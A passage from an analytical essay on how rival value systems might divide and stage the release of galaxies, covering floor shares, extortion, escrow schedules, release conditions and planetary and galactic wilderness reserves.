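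The authors say they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that these systems would enforce only the narrow code. They also acknowledge that settlers might be stuck with a bad code forever. A code written too early could easily be bad, since nobody can yet say which digital minds suffer. The *AI 2040* supplement says that even advanced AI might need to think hard about what counts as torture or slavery. To handle this, the parties could let owners use their floor shares at once for undisputed purposes, but forbid them to create new kinds of minds until the definitions are settled. The right to use floor shares to create such minds would then be in escrow along with the residual.

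### Shares used to make threats

The holder of a secure share could also use it for extortion, by threatening to fill one of its galaxies with misery unless the hedonists give up some of theirs. If the hedonists think a galaxy of misery would be as bad as losing ten happy ones, they should be willing to give up almost ten to prevent it. The threat could work even if the holder weren't cruel, as long as the hedonists believed it, and its success would encourage more threats.

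Universal prohibitions remove the worst threats along with the worst acts, but owners could still threaten to do lawful things that their neighbours hate. An owner who learns how much the conservationists value a pristine galaxy could announce plans to dismantle it, then offer to stop for a price. An outsider might not be able to tell whether the owner really wanted the materials, which would make this an honest trade, or made the plan only to extract payment, which would make it extortion.

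Inalienable floors limit what a victim of extortion can lose. Conservationists who own only their 10 galaxies and can't sign them away have little to offer an extortionist, so there is less point in threatening them. But they also can't buy protection for a galaxy whose owner actually wants to use it. They could buy that protection if they were free to trade what they received from the residual, and they would still be safe from extortion as long as they could refuse threats reliably enough that nobody bothered to make them.

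### Rules that reward grabbing before the division

Floors based on current wealth or power would encourage the scramble for position that the *AI 2040* supplement warns about. The critic of the epilogue expects people to take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. Floors based on a past census avoid this problem, though wealthy parties might refuse to sign an agreement that ignored their strength.

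The proposed 10% for altruists is meant to reward better behaviour. It would set aside 1 billion of 10 billion galaxies. If a million people qualified, each would get 1,000 galaxies, while dividing the remainder equally would give everyone only about 1.1. Many people would try hard to appear altruistic for a prize that large.

Rewarding people for saving the world could also encourage them to take dangerous risks. Suppose someone can either try to save the world, with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance that everyone dies, or let another person try with a 15% chance of success. A selfish person may choose to try, because only the successful rescuer collects the reward and no one would be left to punish a failure. Judges could base rewards on what people had good reason to expect from their actions instead of on the outcome. They could also cap the reward. At 10 galaxies each, a million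 altruists would use just 0.1% of the resources, and a selfish person would have much less to gain from the gamble.

If owners had to reach their galaxies first to keep them, the race for resources could continue after the division. Forethought warns that settlers might then burn up much of what they were racing for to launch more and faster probes, and that the winners would tend to be "locust" value systems, aimed only at acquiring and consuming. Guaranteed minimum shares should therefore be specific regions that stay reserved for their owners however late they arrive.

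## How would release in stages work?

According to a critic of *AI 2040*'s epilogue, the staged schedule in the scenario's space governance supplement releases 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The critic would instead divide only the resources within 1,000 light-years now. The rest would be split into successive shells, each 1,000 light-years deep, and some future contest or civic process would assign the shells one by one.

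### Three schedules compared

The phrase "10% of resources" is ambiguous. If it means a tenth of the original stock, the parties release 10 of 100 galaxies in every round, and the tenth round empties the escrow. If it means a tenth of what remains, they release 10 galaxies, then 9, then 8.1, and about 35 are left after ten rounds. Under this second reading, a value system that appears late could always still receive some resources, though the amount keeps falling.

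Release by distance starts far smaller, with the roughly 10 million stars nearest Earth. Later shells are bigger, but the parties would need about 75 rounds to reach the far edge of the Milky Way and thousands more to cross the nearly empty space before the next large galaxy, so this would be almost full deferral for a very long time.

The table also includes a rough measure of risk, in which each of the 100 galaxies in escrow is assumed to add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a seizure before the next round.

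| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 10 | Left after round 10 | Chance of no seizure before round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original stock | 10% | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| 10% of what remains | 10% | 3.9% | 35% | 57% |
| Shells of 1,000 light-years | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost everything | 39% |

The last figure makes the shells look slightly worse than they are, because a thief who launches towards a distant galaxy today won't get there for millions of years. But the thief's probes may be impossible to overtake, so distance delays this kind of theft but doesn't prevent it.

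### Which galaxies to release first

If each date in the *AI 2040* schedule is ten times later than the one before, the tenth round falls 10 billion years from now. Ord estimates that 80% of the galaxies will be out of reach by then. How much the parties lose depends on the order of release. If they pick each tranche at random, they lose about 10% of all the resources, nearly all of it from the last two tranches. If they release the nearest galaxies first, they lose about 20%, because the furthest tenth will be out of reach within 600 million years and the next tenth within about a billion. If they release the furthest galaxies first, they lose almost nothing.

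So releasing the nearest shells first, as the critic proposes, is the wrong order for anyone who wants to keep as much as possible within reach. Starting nearby does have other advantages, since people with everyday values want nearby resources and trials have to happen where news can get back. The parties could get both benefits by releasing a small region around Earth first and then working inwards from the edge. Few of the people who received distant galaxies would live to see them, and nobody at home would learn anything from them in time.

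Shells have a further drawback if settlers have to stop and wait. Suppose probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, and settlers pause for 100 years at the edge of each shell while others decide who gets the next. They cover each 1,000 light-years in about 1,110 years, an average of 90% of the speed of light. By Ord's cube rule, they end up with about a quarter fewer galaxies. A single delay of 100 years before the first launch would lose only about one galaxy in 50 million. A civilisation would therefore lose far fewer galaxies through one very long pause at the start than through a short pause at every stage.

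Settlers wouldn't need to pause if the parties assigned each shell before anyone reached its edge. That gets harder as settlement spreads. Once the frontier is 10,000 light-years from Earth, a message from one side to the other takes 20,000 years, and in that time the probes could cross about 20 more shells. So after the first few rounds, a vote by everyone would take too long. Either the people nearest the frontier decide, and probably give themselves the next shell, or people on Earth decide long in advance, which gives up much of the benefit of waiting.

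Travel can also provide time to think at no cost, if the parties send probes first and decide afterwards who owns the destination. A probe moving at a fraction *v* of the speed of light takes *d*/*v* years to cover *d* light-years, and a radio message takes *d* years. The parties therefore have *d*(1/*v* − 1) years after launch to make up their minds. At 99% of the speed of light, that is about 10 years for a star 1,000 light-years away and 25,000 years for the Andromeda galaxy. (For much more distant galaxies, the expansion of space changes the sum.)

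A rule that let probes travel but delayed the use of what they reached would hardly change the plans of hedonists who want to fill the universe with welfare. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) argued that they can spread at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the furthest accessible galaxies, and only then turn their resources to producing welfare. The familiar difficulty is trusting whatever controls the probes in the meantime.

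### Will the agreement last until the next round?

Benjamin Franklin left money to two cities for release after 100 and 200 years, but agreements between rival powers rarely last that long. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Given this record, an AI agreement between the United States and China that had no effect for its first fifty years would probably collapse.

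If an agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century to reach a second round, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium to reach a third. To have a 90% chance of lasting the millennium, its yearly risk of collapse would have to be about one in 10,000. A treaty enforced by AGI might be that reliable. Until the parties have such a treaty, a promise about the third round is worth very little and isn't a good reason to accept a poor first tranche.

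What the parties build between rounds also matters. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario, objects to one of the alternative plans, which freezes AI capabilities but lets chip factories keep expanding. Computing power would grow greatly during the freeze, so AI might advance much faster once it ended. The reader would cut chip production instead, so that anyone who left the deal would need a long time to catch up. Similarly, if everyone keeps building launchers while a tranche is closed, they will be much better placed to rush for it, lawfully or not, when it opens.

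### What early tranches can teach

Ten per cent is far more than anyone needs for a trial. In the century before the second round, a probe can travel at most about 50 light-years and still get news back in time. About 1,500 stars are that close, while a tenth of the reachable stars is about 10^20. The parties would therefore be out of contact with almost all of the first tranche when they met to judge the division. After 1,000 years they could have heard from about a million stars.

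They would learn nearly as much from a much smaller first tranche. They could find out whether the probes work, whether people sell their claims as soon as they are allowed to, whether owners obey the prohibitions, and whether the custodian hands over what it owes. They might also learn something about which digital minds can suffer, if owners start with a few of them. No schedule short enough to be useful would let them learn how a settlement changes over a million years of isolation.

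Recipients will also know that others are watching. A group with cruel values could run a colony humanely for a century to qualify for the next tranche, then do as it liked once it had enough resources. So a small trial gives weaker evidence about a group's intentions than about practical matters, such as whether an auction works.

### What venture capital shows about staging

Venture capitalists usually fund new companies in tranches, each tied to a milestone such as a working demonstration or a product launch, and can refuse to pay the next one. This option matters because founders will often keep spending other people's money while there is any chance of success.

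Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested this account on a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors monitored firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more valuable growth prospects and heavier spending on research. Investors in these industries would find it hardest to see how their money was being used or to recover any of it after a failure. By analogy, tranches should be smallest and reviews most frequent where a use of resources is hard to inspect and hard to undo, such as the creation of new kinds of minds. The *AI 2040* schedule does the opposite, giving a tenth of everything to the least experienced owners and then waiting a century.

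Staging also has drawbacks. *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* (Fluck, Garrison and Myers, 2005) models a company that is financed in two rounds and gains value from the founder's effort. The original contract can't set the terms of the second round, so the first investor can later threaten to close the company unless the founder accepts a smaller share. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A founder who expects it works less hard from the start, and over a wide range of assumptions both sides would do better if the investor paid everything at the outset. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, another theoretical paper, finds that the cost of keeping the founder's incentives right can end a project inefficiently early.

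A custodian with discretion over later tranches could do similar damage. Suppose a community can spend the equivalent of 3 galaxies learning to use its first tranche well, and the lessons would make its next tranche worth 10 galaxies more. If the custodian can rewrite the terms and take 80% of that improvement, the community would keep only 2, which is less than it spent. It won't make the effort, and everyone forgoes a net gain of 7.

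Fluck and colleagues find that competition solves the problem. If the first investor commits to letting a syndicate of outside investors join the second round on competitive terms, the founder works harder, and staging beats paying everything upfront in all the cases they report. The nearest equivalent would be several custodians, each able to release part of the next tranche. But unlike investors, who lose their own money when they back a bad company, a custodian might lose nothing by approving a cruel owner, in which case recipients would look for the most lenient custodian. Fixing the terms of later rounds in advance would be safer, although the parties could then make less use of what they learned.

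Unlike a startup, which usually closes if it doesn't get its next round of funding, a value system that doesn't get its next tranche still has its galaxies, and they could support it for billions of years. Withholding later tranches therefore puts pressure only on recipients who want more, who also have the most to gain from seizing the escrow. It puts no pressure on a small community that already has everything it wants, even if that community is mistreating its digital minds.

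A known final round weakens the discipline further, because after the tenth tranche there is no eleventh to earn by behaving well. Releasing a tenth of what remains in each round avoids this, since there is always another round, but each release is smaller than the last. The tenth round releases 3.9 galaxies and the thirtieth releases about half a galaxy.

### How early winners can dominate later rounds

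Staging can leave the weaker side worse off than dividing everything at once. Suppose two value systems split a first tranche of 10 galaxies six to four, and nine more tranches of 10 follow. The result depends on how the parties assign those later tranches.

| Rule for rounds 2 to 10 | Early winner's total | Early loser's total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51 | 49 |
| In proportion to current holdings | 60 | 40 |
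| In proportion to the square of current holdings | 84 | 16 |

The last rule models a contest in which the larger side wins more than its proportional share, as might happen in a war, an auction or a struggle for political influence. The weaker side gets 16 galaxies under staged release with this kind of contest, but would have got 40 under full commitment at the original ratio, so it would do better to insist on a single division at the start.

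The critic who proposed shells concedes the danger, but regards it as a design problem that people can fix between rounds by making adjustments to keep the contest fair. That is true only while the losers of early rounds still have a say in the adjustments. An early winner with most of the usable energy may be able to buy the votes, write the adjustments or ignore them.

The simplest protection is to fix everyone's later shares regardless of what they already hold, for example by giving each person on a closed list an equal claim in every round. The parties could also bar large holders from later contests, but a large holder could then finance a friendly group that qualified. Equal claims are harder to get around, though they don't reward anyone for using a first tranche well.

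Early recipients who use AI to keep their views fixed will also have the same opinions in the second round as in the first. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. The parties could make following that rule a condition of receiving a tranche, but they would have to distinguish people who had used AI to fix their views from people who were just stubborn.

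The advantage might arise before any tranche exists. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a stage in which one actor could outgrow everyone else by taking space resources first. One commenter doubts that this stage adds much, because growth on Earth may be able to accelerate enough to give somebody a decisive lead without going to space. The author replies that space may still favour the first mover, since an industrial explosion there could continue after growth on Earth levelled off. If the commenter is right, equal treatment in the first round won't protect anyone. The parties would need to limit growth on Earth as well, or agree on the schedule while they were still roughly equal.

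### Release conditions

Somebody also has to decide when the next tranche is due. A fixed date is the simplest condition and the hardest to manipulate, at least once the parties have signed. Before that, groups that expect to gain power will argue for a late date, and groups that expect to lose it will argue for an early one. The agreement should also specify whose clock to use, since at 99% of the speed of light about 700 years pass on Earth for every century on a ship. A fixed date keeps the escrow from lasting forever by accident, but it may arrive before anybody has learned anything, and a party that likes the default division can obstruct the inquiry and wait.

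Requiring a supermajority vote for each release would give some groups a veto. If 40% of voters are hedonists, 35% belong to the religious tradition and 25% are conservationists, a two-thirds rule lets either of the two larger groups block a release. The conservationists couldn't block one alone, so the other two groups could release a tranche and share it between themselves. An 80% rule would protect the conservationists, but they are content for galaxies to stay empty and might never vote to release one. Groups could also manufacture voters, just as they could claimants.

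If the vote never passes, the escrow becomes a permanent reserve that most people didn't want. To avoid this, the parties could lower the threshold over time, say from 80% to 70% after 1,000 years and eventually to a simple majority. But a large group could then just wait for the threshold to fall, so the same vote should not determine each group's share.

Some people who discuss coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, support relying on agreement among independent inquiries. One participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion would simulate this process many times and act only where the results agree. Whether this is wise depends on what happens when the results disagree. In the earlier example, developing a region is worth +10 if view A is right and −8 if view B is right. View A is 60% likely to be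 right, and each inquiry is right 80% of the time.

| Condition for developing the region | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One inquiry finds for A | 4.16 |
| Two inquiries both find for A; otherwise the region stays empty for good | 3.71 |
| At least two of three inquiries find for A | 5.04 |
| Two inquiries both find for A; if they disagree, a new pair starts again | 5.46 |

If any disagreement is final, requiring two inquiries to agree does worse than trusting one, because the region too often stays empty when A is right. It does much better if disagreement only leads to more inquiry. These results assume that the inquiries make their mistakes independently. If they are copies of one AI system, they make the same mistakes and every rule in the table is worth 4.16.

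Those who choose the inquirers, train their AI systems or word the question could manipulate this condition most easily. If two inquiries must agree, someone who wants the region left alone needs to corrupt only one, and can keep the region closed for as long as the corruption lasts. If release instead required a majority of three inquiries, they would need to corrupt two. Honest inquiries might also disagree forever, if Forethought is right that people who start from different assumptions often won't converge.

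The parties could therefore allow release once reflection has stalled. If further thought is no longer changing anyone's mind, waiting has no quasi-option value left, only risks. But a stall is hard to recognise. In 1787 Immanuel Kant wrote that logic had not advanced since Aristotle and seemed to be complete. Gottlob Frege published the foundations of modern logic 92 years later. A custodian who treated a century without progress as a stall would have declared logic finished long before Frege's work.

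Both sides could manipulate a finding that the inquiry had stalled. A group that did well under the default division could deny the inquiry money and people until it stopped producing anything new. A group that did badly could keep raising fresh doubts, so that opinion never settled and the custodian never declared a stall. Judges could require a serious, well-funded effort before they considered whether the inquiry had stalled, but a determined group could still outlast them.

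No release condition is safe by itself, so a tranche could have several. It might open when independent inquiries agree or when a panel finds that reflection has stalled. If neither happens by a fixed date, it would open then, with a default division that everyone knows in advance. The date would prevent permanent deadlock, but the default would still affect everyone's behaviour, because a group that liked it would have a reason to make the other conditions fail.

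Conditions can also start a restriction instead of ending one. MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests "if... then" agreements on space that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may find it easy to sign an agreement that doesn't restrict them yet. But a space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to the same size in under seven years, assuming Earth's didn't grow. Companies would also have a reason to record their space business as something else as the threshold approached.

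### Rules that expire, and rules that don't

The same essay recommends "explicitly temporary commitments", under which any major new law or institution would end after a set period unless people reauthorised it. MacAskill thinks this is most compelling where nobody is yet wise enough to know the right answer, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources.

Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar in a letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He took the number from mortality tables, which suggested that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. If medicine ends ageing, that reason for the number disappears, and the case for a review would depend on how fast people learn.

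Forethought also considers measuring the period in "subjective" time, so that a law ends after machines have done a certain amount of computation. This makes sense if AI does most of the thinking, but it makes the law's length in years very hard to predict. A law that lasts for 1,000 times the computation of its first year would run for 1,000 years if the rate of computation stayed constant, and for about ten if it doubled every year. Anyone who wanted the law to end sooner could also run useless computation. To prevent this, the clause would need to count only work on the disputed question, and someone would have to judge what qualified.

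Temporary rules often last longer than planned. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 for three years. It still expires every April, and Parliament renews it each year. West Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949 to serve until the country reunited, but Germany kept it after reuniting in 1990. By contrast, the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended on schedule in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it.

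The consequences of not renewing plausibly explain the difference. Losing income tax would leave a budget gap that no government could accept, while gun owners and manufacturers welcomed the end of the weapons ban. Rules on space are more like income tax. If an agreement that stops people from seizing galaxies lapses, a race begins, so most parties will renew it however much they dislike its terms. The party with the best probes has the least to fear from a race and can demand a bigger share at every renewal. A sunset clause could therefore give that party regular opportunities for hold-up.

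A safer design would let only the rule for dividing the next tranche expire and would keep the ban on seizure in force throughout. If the parties failed to agree on a new rule, the tranche would stay closed until its final date and then follow the default. Tranches already received would keep their old terms, since letting those terms expire wouldn't restore a galaxy that somebody had used up.

The ban itself might end when physics makes it unnecessary. Forethought's plan would put an AI system on every probe, and these systems might switch themselves off after people have settled every reachable star system, ideally once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. Nobody could then seize or destroy a neighbour's galaxy, and no faction can make that separation happen sooner. But owners could still create suffering within their own galaxies, so the case for prohibiting that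 would be as strong as before.

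## What would be achieved by leaving some regions untouched?

People might leave a galaxy empty because they think untouched nature matters in itself, or because they want later decision-makers to be able to choose what to do with it. In the example of 100 galaxies, the conservationists would want a reserve of 20 for nature's sake. The hedonists might accept the same reserve in case they are wrong about happiness. Both groups could agree to leave it empty, but they would disagree about when to open it to settlement.

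### When a reserve may open

If untouched nature matters in itself, finding a better use for a galaxy is no reason to open it, because conservationists knew from the start that galaxies had other uses. They might allow an exception to stop terrible suffering inside the reserve, but no date or vote would end their claim. If a region is instead reserved so that later judges can decide what to do with it, it should open as soon as they know enough to decide, because waiting longer only delays whatever good it could do.

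Suppose an inquiry finds after 1,000 years that the hedonists were right about welfare, but reaches no view on the value of nature. The hedonists would expect all 20 galaxies to open, and the conservationists would call that a breach. The parties could avoid this dispute by labelling each region at the start, with, say, five galaxies as permanent reserves and 15 as reserves until a later judgment. The judges could then make some of the 15 permanent. Because a used galaxy can't be made untouched again, there is a case for requiring stronger evidence to open a reserve than to extend it.

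Current rules for spacecraft mainly protect future scientific research. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan 2025) describes the policy of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body whose rules the main space agencies use as a baseline. NASA requires that the hardware a mission lands on Mars carry fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores in total. The limit is meant to keep Earth's microbes from spoiling the search for life, so this reason for protecting Mars would lapse once the search ended. Some people in the space community also want to protect other worlds for their own sake (Billings, *Should we care about other planets?*). That reason would still apply after the search ended.

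### The one-eighth rule

The most precise proposal for a reserve concerns only the Solar System. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, argue that humanity should use at most one-eighth of its exploitable material for as long as economic growth stays exponential. The other seven-eighths would be wilderness only in the sense that people could visit and study it but not treat it as a resource. Despite the word "wilderness", the paper's argument is about the needs of future people. The reserve could be released if the economy stopped growing exponentially and could not return to exponential growth.

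Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals, so total use goes from an eighth of the available resources to all of them in three doublings. At 3.5% a year, one doubling takes ln 2/ln 1.035, or 20.1 years, and three take 60.4. Elvis and Milligan base the 3.5% on the growth of iron production. World output rose from about 500,000 tons of pig iron a year around 1800 to 500 million tons of steel in 1994, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings in 200 years.

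They think people rarely notice the limits of a resource before the last three doublings, and they want a tripwire at that point. An earlier tripwire, at 1/32 for instance, would depend on longer forecasts, and small errors in the growth rate spoil those. After a century, growth of 3% a year multiplies an economy by 19 and growth of 3.5% multiplies it by 31. (The paper's introduction gives "nearly 20" for 3.5%, but its own table has the correct figure.)

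Elvis and Milligan estimate the iron in the asteroid belt to show that the rule would not be harsh. They put the belt's mass at about 3 × 10^18 tons and assume that 30% of it is iron, like the Earth as a whole. An eighth of that iron is about 1.4 million times the Earth's known reserves of 82 billion tons. They also describe the belt as half a per cent of the Earth's mass, which is ten times too high. The tonnage is more reliable, since the belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. If people leave the four largest asteroids alone, as Elvis and Milligan suggest they might, about 60% of the metal becomes unavailable and the ratio falls to roughly 550,000. That shortens the timetable by less than 30 years, because the loss amounts to little more than one doubling.

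The table gives recalculated timetables for the whole belt at several growth rates, starting from the 2.2 billion tons of iron ore mined worldwide in 2016.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Years to use one-eighth | Years from one-eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 700 | 105 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 420 | 60 |
| 10% | 7 years | 160 | 22 |
| 100% | 1 year | 26 | 3 |

The paper's estimate of 400 years is therefore about right under its assumptions. But space mining won't begin at the Earth's present output. If it began at a million tons a year and grew by 3.5% a year, it would take about 220 years longer to reach the tripwire. The last row matters more for the far future, because self-copying machines might double in number every year, and the tripwire would then give only three years' warning. So a rule that suits an economy growing as it has over the past two centuries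 would offer little protection in an industrial explosion.

Going further out adds little time. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the icy bodies of the Kuiper Belt and the comets of the Oort cloud would together add about seven more doublings, or 140 years. With the belt's mass corrected, their estimates imply about 11 doublings, or 220 years.

The 60 years are also the time people have to stop, and they will use some of the reserve while stopping. When they have used an eighth of the total, they are using 0.43% of it every year. If they then cut extraction steadily to zero over 60 years, they will use a further 13%, leaving about three-quarters of the total instead of seven-eighths. To stay within the eighth, they would have to start slowing down 20 years earlier, when they had used about a sixteenth. If they instead held extraction constant from the one-eighth point, the remaining material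 would last about 200 years.

Elvis and Milligan apply the limit to the Solar System's exploitable material as a whole, so people could mine one group of asteroids heavily if they spared a comparable group. They would usually measure use by surface area on planets and large moons and by mass among asteroids. Material from a special place such as Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double. They admit that interested parties would fight over how to measure use. Helium-3 lies near the surface, for example, so its miners would want to count mass, which would let them strip a large area while using hardly any of the total mass.

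The reasoning doesn't apply to galaxies. If settlers spread at a steady speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so they reach one-eighth of the total volume halfway through the expansion, with billions of years left. But the probes for every reachable galaxy could leave within a few years of one another, so an intergalactic tripwire would have to count probes sent rather than galaxies used.

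### Planetary parks

A limit on the total doesn't determine which places to spare. In *A Planetary Park system for Mars*, Cockell and Horneck (2004) suggested locations for seven parks and a ban on landing uncrewed craft in them. People would enter on foot or by vehicle along fixed routes, or land by rocket in set areas. They would leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind and would sterilise the outsides of their suits and machines. Elvis and Milligan question the ban on uncrewed landings because a crewed landing would surely pollute more.

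In *Mars Lives?*, a talk to a COSPAR symposium, Cockell (2011) listed six candidates for parks on Mars. Olympus Mons, Valles Marineris, the polar caps, desert regions and the Hellas Basin would be protected for their scientific interest, their beauty and the sake of future generations. The landing sites of Viking 1 and Pathfinder would be protected for their scientific and historical value. Cockell also described an "environmentalist's paradox", in which people who want to protect a place must first understand it, so they send spacecraft that damage it. Parks can resolve this because people can learn from similar terrain elsewhere.

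Parks are also a bargain with developers. One of Cockell's options was to reduce regulation outside the parks and let people own land they put to productive use, with an environmental ethic as a counterweight. *Planetary parks twenty years on. Balancing space protection with development* (2024) still presents this balance as the main appeal of parks.

Cockell's talk gives two reasons for a reserve. The first is that land has value of its own. The second is that nobody knows what a place might teach us, so people should keep representative regions off-limits until they really understand them. Cockell would put every park under a single set of regulations. That works for footpaths and litter, but a park kept closed until people understand it needs a rule for when to open it, while a park kept for its own sake should not have such a rule.

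Even on Mars, a park's boundary may not keep microbes out. Cockell and Horneck acknowledge that global dust storms can carry them across the planet, and claim only that their rules would preserve the parks as well as possible.

### Earth and the rest of the cosmos

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't reason about ethics. If someone asked it to rearrange all matter into whatever has the most moral value, the genie might replace humans, who are probably not the best arrangement of matter by most moral standards. Baum and Owe would instead preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life that exists there, and let the genie optimise everything else.

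The main argument for leaving some regions untouched is that neither side would give up much. Preserving the whole Milky Way would set aside one reachable galaxy in 20 billion, and the expansion of space carries about one galaxy out of reach every four months. The preserve would also be a hedge against mistakes. If an AI system misunderstood an order to maximise happiness and filled the rest of the cosmos with smiley faces, Earth would still have its value, provided the same mistake didn't destroy the preserve's boundary.

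But this hedge protects what already exists and leaves later judges very little to decide, because the genie would fill nearly everything else at once. Baum and Owe mention postponement as an alternative but leave others to assess its merits. One of their variants allows for learning. If better methods appeared as the optimised region spread outwards, people would use them further out and leave the inner ring as it was. That would spare the minds there from being replaced, but it would also surround Earth with the earliest and worst attempts.

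Another variant adds "exopreserves" around any inhabited worlds or other places of special value, so that untouched areas are scattered across the map. This would matter a great deal if other life exists, since the simpler plan might destroy it.

### What a good reserve contains

Nobody knows which parts of nature later people will value, and this favours setting aside a representative sample. The sample can be small. If some feature occurs in one galaxy in a million, a random reserve of 10 million galaxies would contain about ten examples, yet use only 0.05% of the 20 billion within reach. Unique places need separate protection, because a random sample of Martian mountains would probably miss Olympus Mons.

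A reserve for later judges has to be much bigger. If they concluded that the original division was badly unfair to some group, 0.05% of the galaxies would be too few to put it right. Variety matters less here, because judges who want to compensate those who hold a new outlook need usable galaxies more than rare ones.

Impatient owners don't want the most distant galaxies, so those may seem the easiest to give up. They will also be the first to pass out of reach, so a reserve there would shrink while people decided what to do with it. Their passing out of reach is an advantage for people who want nature left alone for good, because the expansion of space would eventually protect the reserve without a guard. It therefore makes sense to put permanent reserves near the edge of the reachable region and temporary ones closer in.

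Negotiators should check that a reserve protects something, because a new one adds protection only where somebody could otherwise go. On Ord's figures, about 95% of the observable universe is already beyond anyone's reach, so a conservationist who cares only about how much of nature stays untouched already has most of what they want. Elvis and Milligan count only exploitable material, which excludes the Sun and perhaps Jupiter. Without that condition, people could use up every planet and asteroid and still claim to have left nearly everything alone, because the Sun has more than 99% of the Solar System's mass.

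Scattering a reserve increases the boundary that someone must watch, but makes it less likely that everything is lost at once. A thousand separate spheres have ten times the total surface of a single sphere with the same total volume. If each of 1,000 equal reserves has an independent 10% chance of failure, about 900 will survive. One large reserve with the same risk has the same average loss, but a 10% chance of vanishing completely. Scattering suits anyone who wants a representative sample, because the surviving pieces still show most of the variety. A connected region suits anyone who values a large stretch of space without settlers or traffic.

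### Can anyone defend an empty region?

An empty, undefended reserve is easier to seize than an occupied galaxy, because a thief can take it simply by arriving, without a fight. The Antarctic Treaty puts territorial claims on hold and the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, but neither stops someone from occupying a useful place without claiming it.

*The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) describes how this could happen on the Moon, where a few high points near the poles get sunlight almost all the time. A country could occupy one for prestige or commercial advantage and cite its scientific work there as a reason for rivals not to interfere. Any reserve that admits researchers has the same loophole. Closing the reserve to everyone would remove the excuse, but it would also prevent research that later judges may need.

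A permanent reserve is harder to defend than a temporary one. If the chance of seizure is one in a million each year, a reserve that opens after 1,000 years has a 99.9% chance of lasting until then, but a permanent reserve has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A permanent reserve would need physical isolation, or a yearly risk that keeps falling.

Political protection may not last nearly that long. Elvis and Milligan give the example of the Belovezhskaya Pushcha, an ancient woodland in eastern Europe. They credit its survival through the twentieth century to Soviet officials who could override competing interests, and report that much of it is now at risk.

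Defenders of reserves can reply that neighbours have their own reasons to resist the seizure of a reserve, since it would strengthen whoever carried it out. They can also choose regions that would be of little help in a war, such as a distant galaxy rather than a nearby asteroid whose metal could build probes. Where neighbours are too far away to help, a reserve may need machines inside it, such as the AI guards that Forethought would put on every probe. A few small machines would disturb a galaxy far less than settlers would, though a strict conservationist might object that it would no longer be untouched.

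### Is an empty galaxy a waste?

Suppose the parties reserve 20 of their 100 galaxies and divide the other 80 in the ratio 40:35:25. The hedonists get 32 galaxies instead of 40, and the religious tradition gets 28 instead of 35. The conservationists get 20 instead of 25, but they also get the reserve they wanted, and 15 of its 20 galaxies come from the other two parties' shares. The hedonists can fairly ask why the conservationists don't take their own 25 galaxies and leave them empty.

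That is a good answer for many permanent reserves. A common reserve is still useful where a place such as Mars matters to people who wouldn't own it, or where those who care most about nature aren't represented in the negotiations. It also suits regions held for later judges to assign, since nobody yet knows whom they will choose. The hedonists have less to complain about in that case, because if the judges favour them, they lose only the years of delay.

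Not everyone who loves nature wants space left empty. *Greening the Universe* (Owe, 2022) makes an environmentalist case for expanding into space, based on values found in the Earth's ecosphere. Likavčan quotes the planetary scientist Christopher McKay, who thinks the long-term goal should be to make life in the universe richer and more diverse. On these views, setting aside a lifeless galaxy as a reserve would waste an opportunity to bring life to it.

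Baum and Owe argue that turning Earth into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable, so turning dead planets into Earths is clearly good. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because destroying life on Earth would kill everyone here, while leaving a dead planet alone kills nobody. The argument works for someone who thinks creating a good life matters as much as saving one, but many conservationists deny this.

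### Suffering in the wild

A reserve might contain animals, or something like them. In many species on Earth, most animals die soon after birth. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two grow into adults that breed. If life elsewhere is similar and can feel pain, leaving it alone could allow enormous suffering to continue for billions of years.

The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, whose "planetocentric ethics" Likavčan discusses, doubts that humans have the knowledge or wisdom to help an ecosystem reach its potential, since they are not even good at this on Earth. This is a strong objection to intervening now, but it would be weaker if later decision-makers understood ecosystems far better. A reserve with sentient life in it should therefore stay open to review, even if the conservationists would prefer to settle the question permanently.

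Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and a lifeless reserve contains no suffering. The risk is that someone introduces life, by accident or out of enthusiasm. People who worry about wild animal suffering would then agree with conservationists, because a strict reserve keeps animals from spreading. Both groups would want a careful survey before closing a region. McKay warns that sterile exploration is expensive and rules out human explorers, who may be needed to determine whether a world has life.

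### Leaving things alone is also a choice

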